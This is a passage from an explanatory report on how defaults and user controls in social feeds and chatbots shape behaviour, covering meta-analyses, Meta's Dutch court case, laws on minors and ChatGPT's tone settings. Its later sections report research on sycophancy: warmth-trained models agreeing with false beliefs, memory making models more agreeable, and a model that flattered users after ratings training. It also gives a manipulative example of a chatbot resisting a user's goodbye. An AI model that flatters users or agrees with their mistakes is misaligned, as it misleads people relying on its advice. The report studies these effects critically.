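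Changing a setting takes effort that most people would rather spend on something else. They may also read the default as advice, assuming that Instagram opens on the ranked feed because the company tried both feeds and found that one better. And people tend to treat what they already have as normal, so switching feels like giving something up. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these three reasons for keeping a default ease, endorsement and endowment.

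In apps, a fourth cause is that many people don't know there is anything to change. An organ donation form with an opt-out box shows the choice to everyone who fills it in. But Meta put its feed without profiling (one that doesn't use a record of the user's behaviour) behind a logo, according to the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025). Someone could therefore use Instagram every day without learning that this feed existed.

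White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had a larger effect when people had less time to decide. Few people spend long on the set-up screens of a new app.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. Each data set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. The default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. So if 35 people in 100 choose an option when they have to opt in, about 62 will have it when they have to opt out.

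Results varied widely around the average. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other decisions, perhaps because people care less about purchases. They also worked better when the design made the default look like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort needed to opt out made no measurable difference, but the experiments seldom varied it much. Real institutions can vary it far more, as Chile did when it replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a separate estimate of 0.58 for defaults, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00, based on only 14 observations.

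These averages could be too high if researchers publish only the experiments that work. Researchers have long argued about this publication bias in studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) found a fairly substantial average effect across all kinds. Two replies, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), corrected the same data for publication bias and got an average close to zero. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises a later analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses and got different results depending on the method of correction.

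| What the analysis pooled | Average effect (standard deviations) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| All nudges (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 (Maier and colleagues); about 0 (Szaszi and colleagues) |
| Nudges that restructure a choice, including defaults (Maier and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.12, plausible range 0 to 0.43 |
| 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudges (*Emotion Beyond Bias*) | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |

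The correction raised the estimate for defaults because the pattern of results suggested that large effects were missing. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against relying on this check when results vary so much. Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided for the group that includes defaults, and they give no separate figure for defaults.

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates in the disputed data are positive. The models that correct for publication bias assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of their average, so an average near zero implies that a great many nudges backfired and that nobody published those results. But the published record would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. The blog Data Colada argues that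 neither the original average nor the corrected ones are meaningful, because they combine studies with too little in common.

Nudges have smaller effects outside academic journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports figures from DellaVigna and Linos, who found that nudges in academic papers raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, while those in 126 trials by two government nudge units raised it by 1.4. Their comparison left out changes of default, so it can't show that the effects of defaults shrink too. Defaults probably have a large effect in most products, but 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular one. The effect could easily be larger in a feed or a chatbot, where many users never see the choice.

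### Published usage figures

The best figure for a feed comes from X, where 76% of the users recruited for Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 trial said they were on the ranked default and 24% said they were on the chronological feed. These figures are self-reported and come from American survey panel members who used X at least several times a month. The chronological tab was easy to find because it was right beside the default. Presumably, fewer people would choose an alternative three menus deep.

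There seems to be no published figure for the share of Facebook, Instagram or TikTok users who choose a feed without profiling. According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta has offered most of its Dutch users a choice of two feeds on Facebook and Instagram since early 2026, so it should have a good figure for the Netherlands.

A YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, reported in People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, found that 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and only 9% were opposed. Campaign groups commissioned the poll, and the proposal promised people content they had decided they wanted to see, which is hard to turn down. The 61% is a stated preference, and it would be surprising if even half of those people went looking for the setting to turn profiling off.

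For chatbots, the most informative numbers concern reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to select one from a menu. GPT-5 then introduced a router, software that decides whether a question needs a quick answer or a slow one (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes how it learns partly from the moments when users switch models themselves). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, released figures within days of the launch, which Willison (2025) quoted:

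| Share using a reasoning model each day | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The first column mostly counts people who chose a reasoning model, while the second also counts people whose questions the router sent to one. The jump therefore doesn't show that 6% of free users had wanted slower answers all along. But if the router was reasonably good at picking questions that might benefit from more thought, people's choices from the old menu had revealed little about which questions those were.

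In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, so they had to select reasoning by hand again. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes it to most users not wanting to wait, and both explanations could be true.

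The closest figure to a measure of how many users choose a personality is OpenAI's (2026) announcement on 29 January that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT also offers base styles such as "Friendly", controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and custom instructions, which are users' standing notes about how it should respond. There seem to be no published figures on how many people use any of these. Even a complete count would miss people who type "stop flattering me" into the conversation instead.

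### How forty users become two

In a hypothetical app with 100 users, 40 would prefer the alternative to the default if they had tried both. Only 12 of those 40 know the alternative exists, and six of the 12 switch to it. When the app later resets the setting, four of the six give up or fail to notice, so only two users still have the alternative.

share using the alternative = share who would prefer it × share of those who know about it × share of those who switch × share of those who stay switched

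= 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.33 ≈ 0.02

The company's dashboard shows 98% of users on the default. A manager who concludes that 98% prefer it would be wrong about 38 people, who are on the default but prefer the alternative. At another company, the same figure might match users' preferences, because only two users want the alternative and both found it, switched and stayed. A manager can't tell from the usage figure alone which of these situations applies.

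Because the shares multiply, small obstacles can together have a large effect. If the app stopped resetting the setting, six people would be using the alternative instead of two. If everyone knew about the alternative but the resets continued, 20 would switch and about seven would still be using it later. With both changes, 20 people would be using it, ten times the original number, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Resets like this do happen. *Ineffective by design* (DSA Observatory, 2026) lists, in its account of the Dutch case, the complaint that Meta reapplied the profiled feed at the start of every session.

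The share of users who choose an alternative to the default is better treated as a minimum estimate of how many prefer it. People who have found an alternative, selected it and kept it probably want it, so the X figure suggests that at least about a quarter of those recruited preferred newest-first. It doesn't show how many of the other 76% actively preferred ranking.

### What the GPT-4o figure measures

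OpenAI's 0.1% reflects an obstacle beyond the others, because most people weren't allowed to choose. 9to5Mac's *GPT-5 rollout update* (2025) reported that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 for paying customers, most of whom got access through the $20-a-month Plus plan. Free users could not select it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 daily users pay (the 50 is invented), and one of those 50 uses GPT-4o. That person is 0.1% of all users but 2% of those who had the option. If another 200 users on the free plan missed GPT-4o, the count would not include them. OpenAI did not say whether its "users" included people on the free plan. If it counted only people with access, the 0.1% does not need this correction, though those people still had to find the model and select it.

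The words "each day" also matter, because someone who opens GPT-4o only on Sundays to work on a novel is counted on just one day in seven. If every user opened it one day a week, and they were spread evenly across the days, seven times as many people would use it in a week as on any single day.

By January, people who had wanted GPT-4o for its warmth also had other ways to get that warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it had added the warmth controls. The 0.1% are therefore people who still wanted GPT-4o itself, even with its weaker answers, so their share is weak evidence of how many users want a warmer default.

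GPT-4o was the default before GPT-5, and nearly all free users stayed with it. Six months later, almost nobody used it. People's opinion of GPT-4o can't have changed that much, so at least one of these figures, and probably both, mostly reflects how OpenAI presented its models. The usage count still had consequences, because Altman had said in August, in a post that Willison quoted, that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep offering older models.

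Later figures will have the same flaw. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave every ChatGPT user a new default model in May 2026, and that only paying users could keep the previous one for another three months. A more recent OpenAI help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free and Go users, who cannot use the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether low use means that people don't care

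A simpler explanation for low usage is that most people don't mind which version they get. Finding a setting might take two minutes, so leaving it alone is sensible if the alternative is only slightly better. On this view, the 98 users on the default are mostly content, and the company should stop worrying about them.

Several findings support this. Instagram's head, Mosseri, said in September 2026 that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). If so, people who ignore the chronological option aren't missing much. In the X trial, participants who had to change feeds dropped out only slightly more often than those who kept theirs (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers were paying them to stay. Milli and colleagues' participants barely preferred one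 set of tweets to the other. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which a nudge's success depended on whether people already wanted the option it favoured.

Mosseri has an interest in the matter, since he was speaking while Australia was consulting on making platforms offer a newest-first feed. A company's test may also be misleading because it includes people who wouldn't choose that feed. Average satisfaction can fall when everyone is moved to newest-first even if a quarter of them are happier, and those are the people who would use the option.

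Indifference probably explains the behavior of a large share of feed users, but the 24% on X makes it hard to believe that it explains nearly everyone's. For chatbots, the published numbers are too limited to support either view. People can also easily be indifferent to an alternative they have never tried.

### Randomised defaults and forced choice

A company can find out how much of a feed's usage comes from its being the default by randomly assigning new users' default feed. Suppose half start on a ranked feed and half on a chronological one, and the app keeps any change they make. A month later, 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are on the ranked feed. This suggests that about 30% of people end up on the ranked feed wherever they start, 10% end up on the chronological feed either way, and the other 60% keep whichever feed they are given.

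That 60% still includes both people who don't care which feed they get and people who don't know there is another one. The company could show a random half of them a notice describing the other feed, with a button that switches them permanently. If many of them press it and stay with the other feed, they had kept the default because they didn't know about the alternative. If hardly any do, they are content or indifferent.

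The more direct method is to force a choice at sign-up, with neither option pre-selected. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention this as an alternative to setting a default but left comparisons with forced choice out of their average. Their 27 points is therefore the gap between two opposite defaults, and it does not measure how far either default moves people from what they would choose if asked.

Forced choice can mislead, because people who don't care also have to press something. Suppose only two of the 100 users want the alternative, while the other 98 don't care and press whichever button is on top. All 100 choose the alternative when it is on top, but only two do when the default is on top. A company that ran only the first version would wrongly conclude that all its users wanted a change. If instead 40 people really want the alternative and 60 want the default, 40 choose the alternative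 in either order. So the company should randomise the order and treat the gap between the two results as a measure of indifference. A "no preference" button would also help.

The timing of the question matters, particularly for chatbots, because people signing up are in a hurry and the labels "friendly" and "direct" mean little before the first conversation. It would be better to ask after a week of use, and to show users two replies to a question they have asked. Their choices would show which manner they want, but not necessarily which one serves them well, given how much Cheng and colleagues' participants liked the chatbot that took their side.

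These estimates don't require interrupting every user. With 2,500 randomly selected users, the margin of error on a percentage is about two points (roughly 1 ÷ √2,500), which is easily small enough to tell 40% from 2%.

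## Building controls that users can find and that work

Better controls can help people who would prefer an alternative to the default but never find it, or lose it when their settings reset. Platforms have offered ways to leave ranked feeds since 2009, but most were hard to find or didn't last. Chatbot companies now offer similar controls, but a setting meant to change only a chatbot's tone may also change its advice.

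### Four ways out of a ranked feed

Facebook has had a newest-first view for most of its history, usually called "Most Recent". For years people had to find it in a menu, and Facebook would return them to the ranked feed after a while. In July 2022 the company added a more visible tab called Feeds, which showed the newest posts first and left out suggested posts. The app still opened on the ranked Home tab, so people who preferred Feeds had to switch to it on every visit.

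Twitter's 2018 switch for turning off the ranked timeline was much easier to find, because it was an icon at the top of the timeline. The ranked timeline came back once the user had been away from the app for a while. People who switched kept the same screen and buttons, and lost mainly Twitter's help in catching up after a day away.

Instagram's 2022 "Following" and "Favorites" views were harder to find because they were behind the Instagram logo. Favorites shows posts from up to 50 accounts that the user picks, so it suits someone who mostly wants to keep up with family. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, notes that the app went back to the profiled feed once the user closed it, whichever of the two views they had chosen. According to DSA Observatory, critics also complained that people who switched got a noticeably different interface without some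 essential functions.

Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets users choose their feeds. Anyone with the technical skill can write a feed, meaning a rule for selecting and ordering posts, and other people can add it to their home screen as a tab. One person might keep a newest-first tab, a ranked one and one that shows only posts about birds. The tabs stay where the user put them, and choosing one doesn't remove functions from the rest of the app. But finding a good feed among thousands takes effort, and a volunteer who runs one can shut it down.

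A German court recently named Bluesky and Mastodon, another open network, as positive examples of networks that could keep their legal protection as hosts of other people's posts. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, welcomes the reasoning about user control but points out that the court got Bluesky's feeds wrong. Bluesky offers a ranked feed called Discover as well as a newest-first one. If a court studying the matter could misunderstand the options, new users probably do too.

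A company can reasonably argue for resetting people's choices, because someone who switches feeds by accident may not realise why the app has become dull and may stop using it. But a label at the top of the screen naming the current feed would solve that problem without overriding people who switched on purpose. Saving people's choices shouldn't be very hard either, since Twitter's website began to remember the user's last tab two weeks after the 2023 redesign.

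### Whether YouTube's feedback buttons work

Many people like a ranked feed but want less of something in it. YouTube gives them several buttons for this, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested whether pressing them changes what YouTube recommends. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a tool that recorded their recommendations, and analysed about 568 million videos. In a randomised experiment, volunteers rejected videos they didn't want, and the researchers counted a "bad recommendation" whenever YouTube later offered something similar. Research assistants judged which videos were similar, with help from a machine learning model.

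| Control | Bad recommendations prevented | Still arriving, out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

On 8 December 2021, a volunteer who wanted no more medical horror stories removed one from their YouTube history, a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. A week later YouTube suggested a video about a man who drank a lava lamp, and it was still suggesting similar videos three months after that.

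Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people about the controls. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% saw no change in their recommendations after using them and 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped. Another 23% had mixed results, often because the videos disappeared for a while and then returned. People who install a tool to investigate YouTube are probably more annoyed by its recommendations than most, so the survey may overstate how often the controls fail. This matters less for the experiment, which compared the controls with one another among similar people.

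Part of the trouble may be ambiguous labels. "Not interested" could refer to this video, this channel or everything about strange injuries, and YouTube may apply it only to the video when the user means the whole subject. "Don't recommend channel" is much less ambiguous, which may be why it worked best, but it doesn't block videos on the same subject from other channels.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is even more ambiguous. Leila, the nurse with the café plan, might press it because the chatbot praised her too much. She couldn't tell whether this would affect her next conversation or only add to the ratings used to train a later model. In April 2025 OpenAI did use such ratings in training, and the resulting model flattered everybody more. A button like this should be labeled with what it will change and for how long.

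### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns some of these design questions into law in three articles. Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people or interfere with their free choice. Article 27 requires platforms to be open about the workings of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts. When a platform offers more than one way of ordering posts, the article's third paragraph requires a control for choosing between them that users can reach directly and easily from where the posts appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

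Meta did offer such an option on Facebook and Instagram, so the dispute was about how it offered it. Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam that September. It used a fast procedure because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October.

On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that the option was too hard to reach on Instagram's Android home page, in Instagram's Reels (the section for short videos), and on Facebook's home page and Reels. It also objected to the resets, reasoning that switching to a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, so Meta couldn't plausibly treat moving to another part of the app as a decision to switch back. Making people choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, and Golunova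 reports that the court treated this as a dark pattern under Article 25.

The court gave Meta two weeks to comply with two orders, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) later set out in its judgment. Meta had to keep a user's choice when the user moved to another section or reopened the app, and it had to make the option directly and easily accessible in the places the court had listed. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The court pointed to Meta's own comments sections as a model, where people could simply press "For you" or "Latest".

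Meta argued that any measures should end with the election, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. DSA Observatory points out that together these arguments would mean never complying. On 28 October the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year, in effect accepting that two weeks was unrealistic, so Dutch users voted before the new controls arrived. Meta released them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though it had said it needed at least six. It left about 4% of users on the old interface until mid-March, saying it had bugs to fix.

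By the time the appeal was heard on 26 January, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in a full trial. The appeal court's judgment of 10 March therefore dealt mostly with urgency and the penalty. The court held that the case was still urgent after the election, because Bits of Freedom was trying to stop a continuing breach. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because the old one gave Meta too little reason to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Even the higher maximum is small for Meta, since Facebook took in about $10 million an hour in 2020.

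Bits of Freedom also argued that a small "v" beside the words "For you" was too obscure a way to reach the other feed on iPhones. The court disagreed, because people commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. It declined to consider the functions that people lost when they switched, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. The court has therefore not decided in this case whether a platform may make the alternative feed worse to use.

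Checking whether Meta obeyed the court's orders took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes testers who kept finding different interfaces on different accounts. Meta was running A/B tests on the controls, so the testers couldn't easily tell an experiment from a bug or a failure to comply. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta was following all the orders, but it and Meta still disagreed about whether Meta had done so on time. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law without reopening the facts. Sterling's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* quotes a spokesperson who was confident that the company complies with the DSA.

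The orders cover only the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom (2026) complains that users in the rest of the EU still lack the same choice, and the European Commission has not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3). These articles also concern systems that recommend content, so they don't obviously apply to a chatbot's manner. But the reasoning about resets would easily apply to chatbots, because a user who has asked a chatbot to be blunt doesn't change her mind by opening a new conversation.

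### Laws that set the default for minors

The DSA lets platforms keep the ranked feed as the default and regulates how users opt out of it. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 changes the default for anyone under 18. Large platforms may not show minors feeds based on their past likes and other engagement, or send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. WNYC's *New Yorkers will have to prove they're adults to scroll* notes that a parent can consent to both. A 16-year-old who wants the ranked feed can't turn it on alone, so this default is harder to change than any the platforms chose.

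The state published its final rules on 28 July 2026. Platforms must use outside companies to check ages. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes services that do this by scanning a face or looking up where an email address has been used before. People can show a government document but don't have to. Adults will also have to prove their age to keep their current feed, so a default for children slightly inconveniences everyone else. The rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has asked a federal judge to block them first, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026).

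California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. It also requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor a personalised feed, and it restricts notifications at night and during school hours. NetChoice challenged that law too. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it while the case continued, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The law applies at first to users the platform knows are minors, and platforms must start checking ages on 1 January 2027.

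California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must start filing annual reports with the state in July 2027.

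SB 243 sets a default for interruptions and leaves the companion's personality mostly to the company. A chatbot could give the reminder every three hours and still answer a goodbye with "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". Legislators may have found a rule about hours easier to write than one about flattery. A court can check a timer, but it would need something like a published specification to decide whether a chatbot had agreed too readily.

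### Presets and tone settings in chatbots

ChatGPT has the most detailed personality controls among the large chatbots. A user opens the profile menu and selects "Personalization" to find a menu called "Base style and tone", which offers a default and six presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Below that menu, the user can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis each to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these settings to 19 December 2025. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* reports that, over a weekend of use, each change affected the replies at once.

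Other companies have offered similar controls. Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot three modes in 2023, called Creative, Balanced and Precise, and later dropped them. Anthropic added styles to Claude in November 2024, including Concise, Explanatory and Formal, and users can create their own from a writing sample. Google's Gemini lets people save standing instructions about how it should respond.

According to OpenAI's help page, a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do. It also doesn't apply to documents that ChatGPT writes for the user, so someone who has picked Cynical can still get a polite email to a landlord. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* specifies that setting warmth to Less should make the tone more neutral while keeping replies as long and complete as before.

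OpenAI's examples suggest that manner and content are harder to separate than this. In one, somebody read a user's message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and the user asks whether they are overthinking things. With the Professional personality, the chatbot answers, "yes, you're probably overthinking it". With Efficient, it answers, "Without more data you cannot conclude anything." With the default, it first reassures the user that such worries are normal. The same sensible person could give any of these replies on different days, but a user who wanted to know whether to worry would get somewhat different answers.

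The description of Candid goes further, because it includes honest feedback that points out "risks, gaps, and trade-offs". For Leila, one risk might be the café across the road. If the chatbot mentions the café only under Candid, the preset has changed the substance of the reply, and people who never open the menu get worse advice. A company can reasonably let users choose how gently they hear bad news, but a tone setting should not determine whether they hear it.

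### Why a warmer tone can bring more errors

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* shows how a change of tone can affect substance. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

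The researchers tested each model before and after on questions with clear answers. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when an added sentence made the user sound sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

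Retraining a model on almost anything can have side effects, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth therefore probably caused most of the warm models' extra errors, although the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.

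Setting ChatGPT's warmth to More probably adds an instruction rather than retraining the model, and OpenAI did describe its January 2026 change to the default personality as a system prompt update. The most relevant result therefore comes from the test in which the researchers told three models to be warm instead of training them to be. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but when users stated mistaken beliefs, the accuracy of two of the models fell by up to 12 and 14 points.

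These figures may not apply to current products. The models tested are old, companies use more elaborate training than the researchers did, and people may seldom combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. But the tests used questions whose answers anyone can look up, and a chatbot has far more room to agree when it gives advice about a marriage or a café. The researchers found early signs that warm models also sided with users too often in personal disputes.

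The cause is less clear. Human writing may contain few examples of people comforting and contradicting someone at the same time, so a model that learns one habit loses some of the other. If so, training on conversations that do both, such as a skilled therapist's, might help. The paper suggests this but did not test it.

### Memory as an unlabelled personality setting

A chatbot can become more agreeable without anyone changing its tone setting. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, sometimes with no background and sometimes with a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them. Another model judged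 whether each reply told the user they had done anything wrong.

Profiles like these resemble what a chatbot's memory feature stores, and they had the largest effect in three of the five models. Excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile but became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, which suggests that a chatbot can remember its users without flattering them more. However, the study had only 38 students, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

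Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after the researchers gave them invented conversations that contained none. A long conversation may therefore make a model more agreeable whatever its topic, and starting a new one could help.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's opinions only when the model had guessed those opinions correctly. The shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed the opinions of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45%.

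Memory can also interfere with presets. OpenAI's help page warns that a saved memory may override a personality or make it less visible. Suppose Leila picks Candid and then spends a month telling ChatGPT about her exhaustion on the ward and her hopes for the café. Her setting still reads Candid, but those memories may make the replies gentler. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the researchers suggest companies let users moderate personalisation in long conversations. A simpler version would be a button that answers the same question again without using anything the chatbot remembers. If the two answers disagreed about her resignation, Leila would learn that the chatbot's memories might be affecting its advice.

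### What companies keep out of users' hands

No preset turns off a chatbot's safety rules. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. Under these principles, the assistant should refuse violent or sexual role-play with teenagers and should not help them hide self-harm, whatever personality they have chosen. YouTube similarly gives viewers no setting to undo its demotion of borderline videos.

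Companies sometimes have a good reason to override a user's choice. A person in a manic episode may sincerely want a chatbot that agrees with everything, and a setting that allowed this would do the most harm to the people who most wanted it. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would send conversations that showed acute distress to a particular model even if the user had selected another one, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked. People who only wanted to vent may resent the switch, and the company has to weigh their irritation against the cases where switching helps.

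Users also can't keep the model underneath their settings, so a preset's behaviour can change even if its name doesn't. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3, another older model, after 90. Someone who had spent a year adjusting instructions to suit GPT-4.5 could keep them, but they might work differently with its successor.

A control can stop working as users expect by mistake. ChatGPT lets users choose how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the settings because it had found that people preferred faster replies. It unintentionally shortened the Extended setting too, and didn't restore it until 4 February. For those 25 days, users who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before, though the menu still showed Extended as selected.

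### Four checks for any control

These cases suggest four questions about any control: whether users can find it, whether it lasts, whether it changes the product's behaviour, and whether users lose other features by using it. The table applies these questions to Instagram's newest-first feed in the Netherlands and to ChatGPT's warmth setting.

| Check | Instagram's newest-first feed (Netherlands) | ChatGPT's warmth setting |
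|---|---|---|
| Can users find it? | Fairly easily, from the screen where the posts appear | Less easily, because it is in a settings menu away from the conversation |
| Does it last? | Yes, since January 2026, including after the app closes | Partly. It carries over to new chats, but memories, instructions and new models can weaken it |
| Does it change behaviour? | Yes, and users can confirm it from the timestamps | It changes the tone at once; its effect on advice is unknown |
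| Does it cost other features? | Yes, according to Bits of Freedom; the appeal court didn't rule on this | None that OpenAI mentions, but More may reduce accuracy |

A company can cheaply test whether users can find a control. It can give 20 ordinary users a phone, ask them to make the feed show the newest posts or to make the chatbot less gushing, and count how many succeed within a minute. It shouldn't tell them the name of the setting, since real users won't know it. Chatbots have an advantage because a user can type the request. The chatbot could then offer to save it as a lasting preference, so users wouldn't have to find the menu.

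A tester can check whether a choice lasts by making it, closing the app, and returning the next day, a week later, and after the next update. For a chatbot, the tester should also check the replies, because the menu can be wrong, as it was with the Extended setting. Asking the same twenty questions after every update would reveal a large change in the replies.

The third check takes the most work for a chatbot. A tester could write 200 business plans, each with one serious flaw, and submit them all with warmth set to Default and again with it set to More. Suppose the replies mention the flaw in 120 cases (60%) under Default and 96 (48%) under More. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 10 points, so this 12-point gap would suggest that roughly one user in eight misses a warning under More that they would have received under Default. If the counts were 120 and 117, the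 tester would have no evidence that the setting changed anything beyond tone. Half the plans should come with a sentence about how tired or hopeful the writer is, because the warm models did worst on messages like that.

On a feed, a tester can easily find lost features by listing everything the ranked version can do and trying each item in the other version. A chatbot may instead lose accuracy, which no user will notice from a few pleasant conversations. If More fails the test with the business plans, the company should fix it before release, perhaps by adding an instruction to mention serious problems whatever the tone. It would then have to run the 200 plans again, because the instruction might not work. The models in the warmth study became less accurate even though they were trained on replies that were supposed to keep the facts the same.

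## Testing what a default does to people

Running 200 business plans through a chatbot shows how its replies change with a setting, but not how months of such replies affect the people who read them. Those people may become lonelier or more certain that they are right, or they may barely change. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people different defaults and follow them over time. They have run such trials for up to six months with feeds and about four weeks with chatbots.

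### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram used invitations at the top of the feed to ask American adults to join a study of the coming election. Around 40,000 people volunteered for the part that tested the feed, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly moved some of them to a newest-first feed for three months and left the others on the ranked one. The team included both Meta researchers and outside academics.

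People on the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the study. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. People also saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of posts, against 53.7% on the ranked feed).

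The researchers had predicted that the newest-first feed would reduce affective polarisation, which means hostility towards supporters of the other party. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The newest-first feed had no detectable effect on these feelings, opinions about issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

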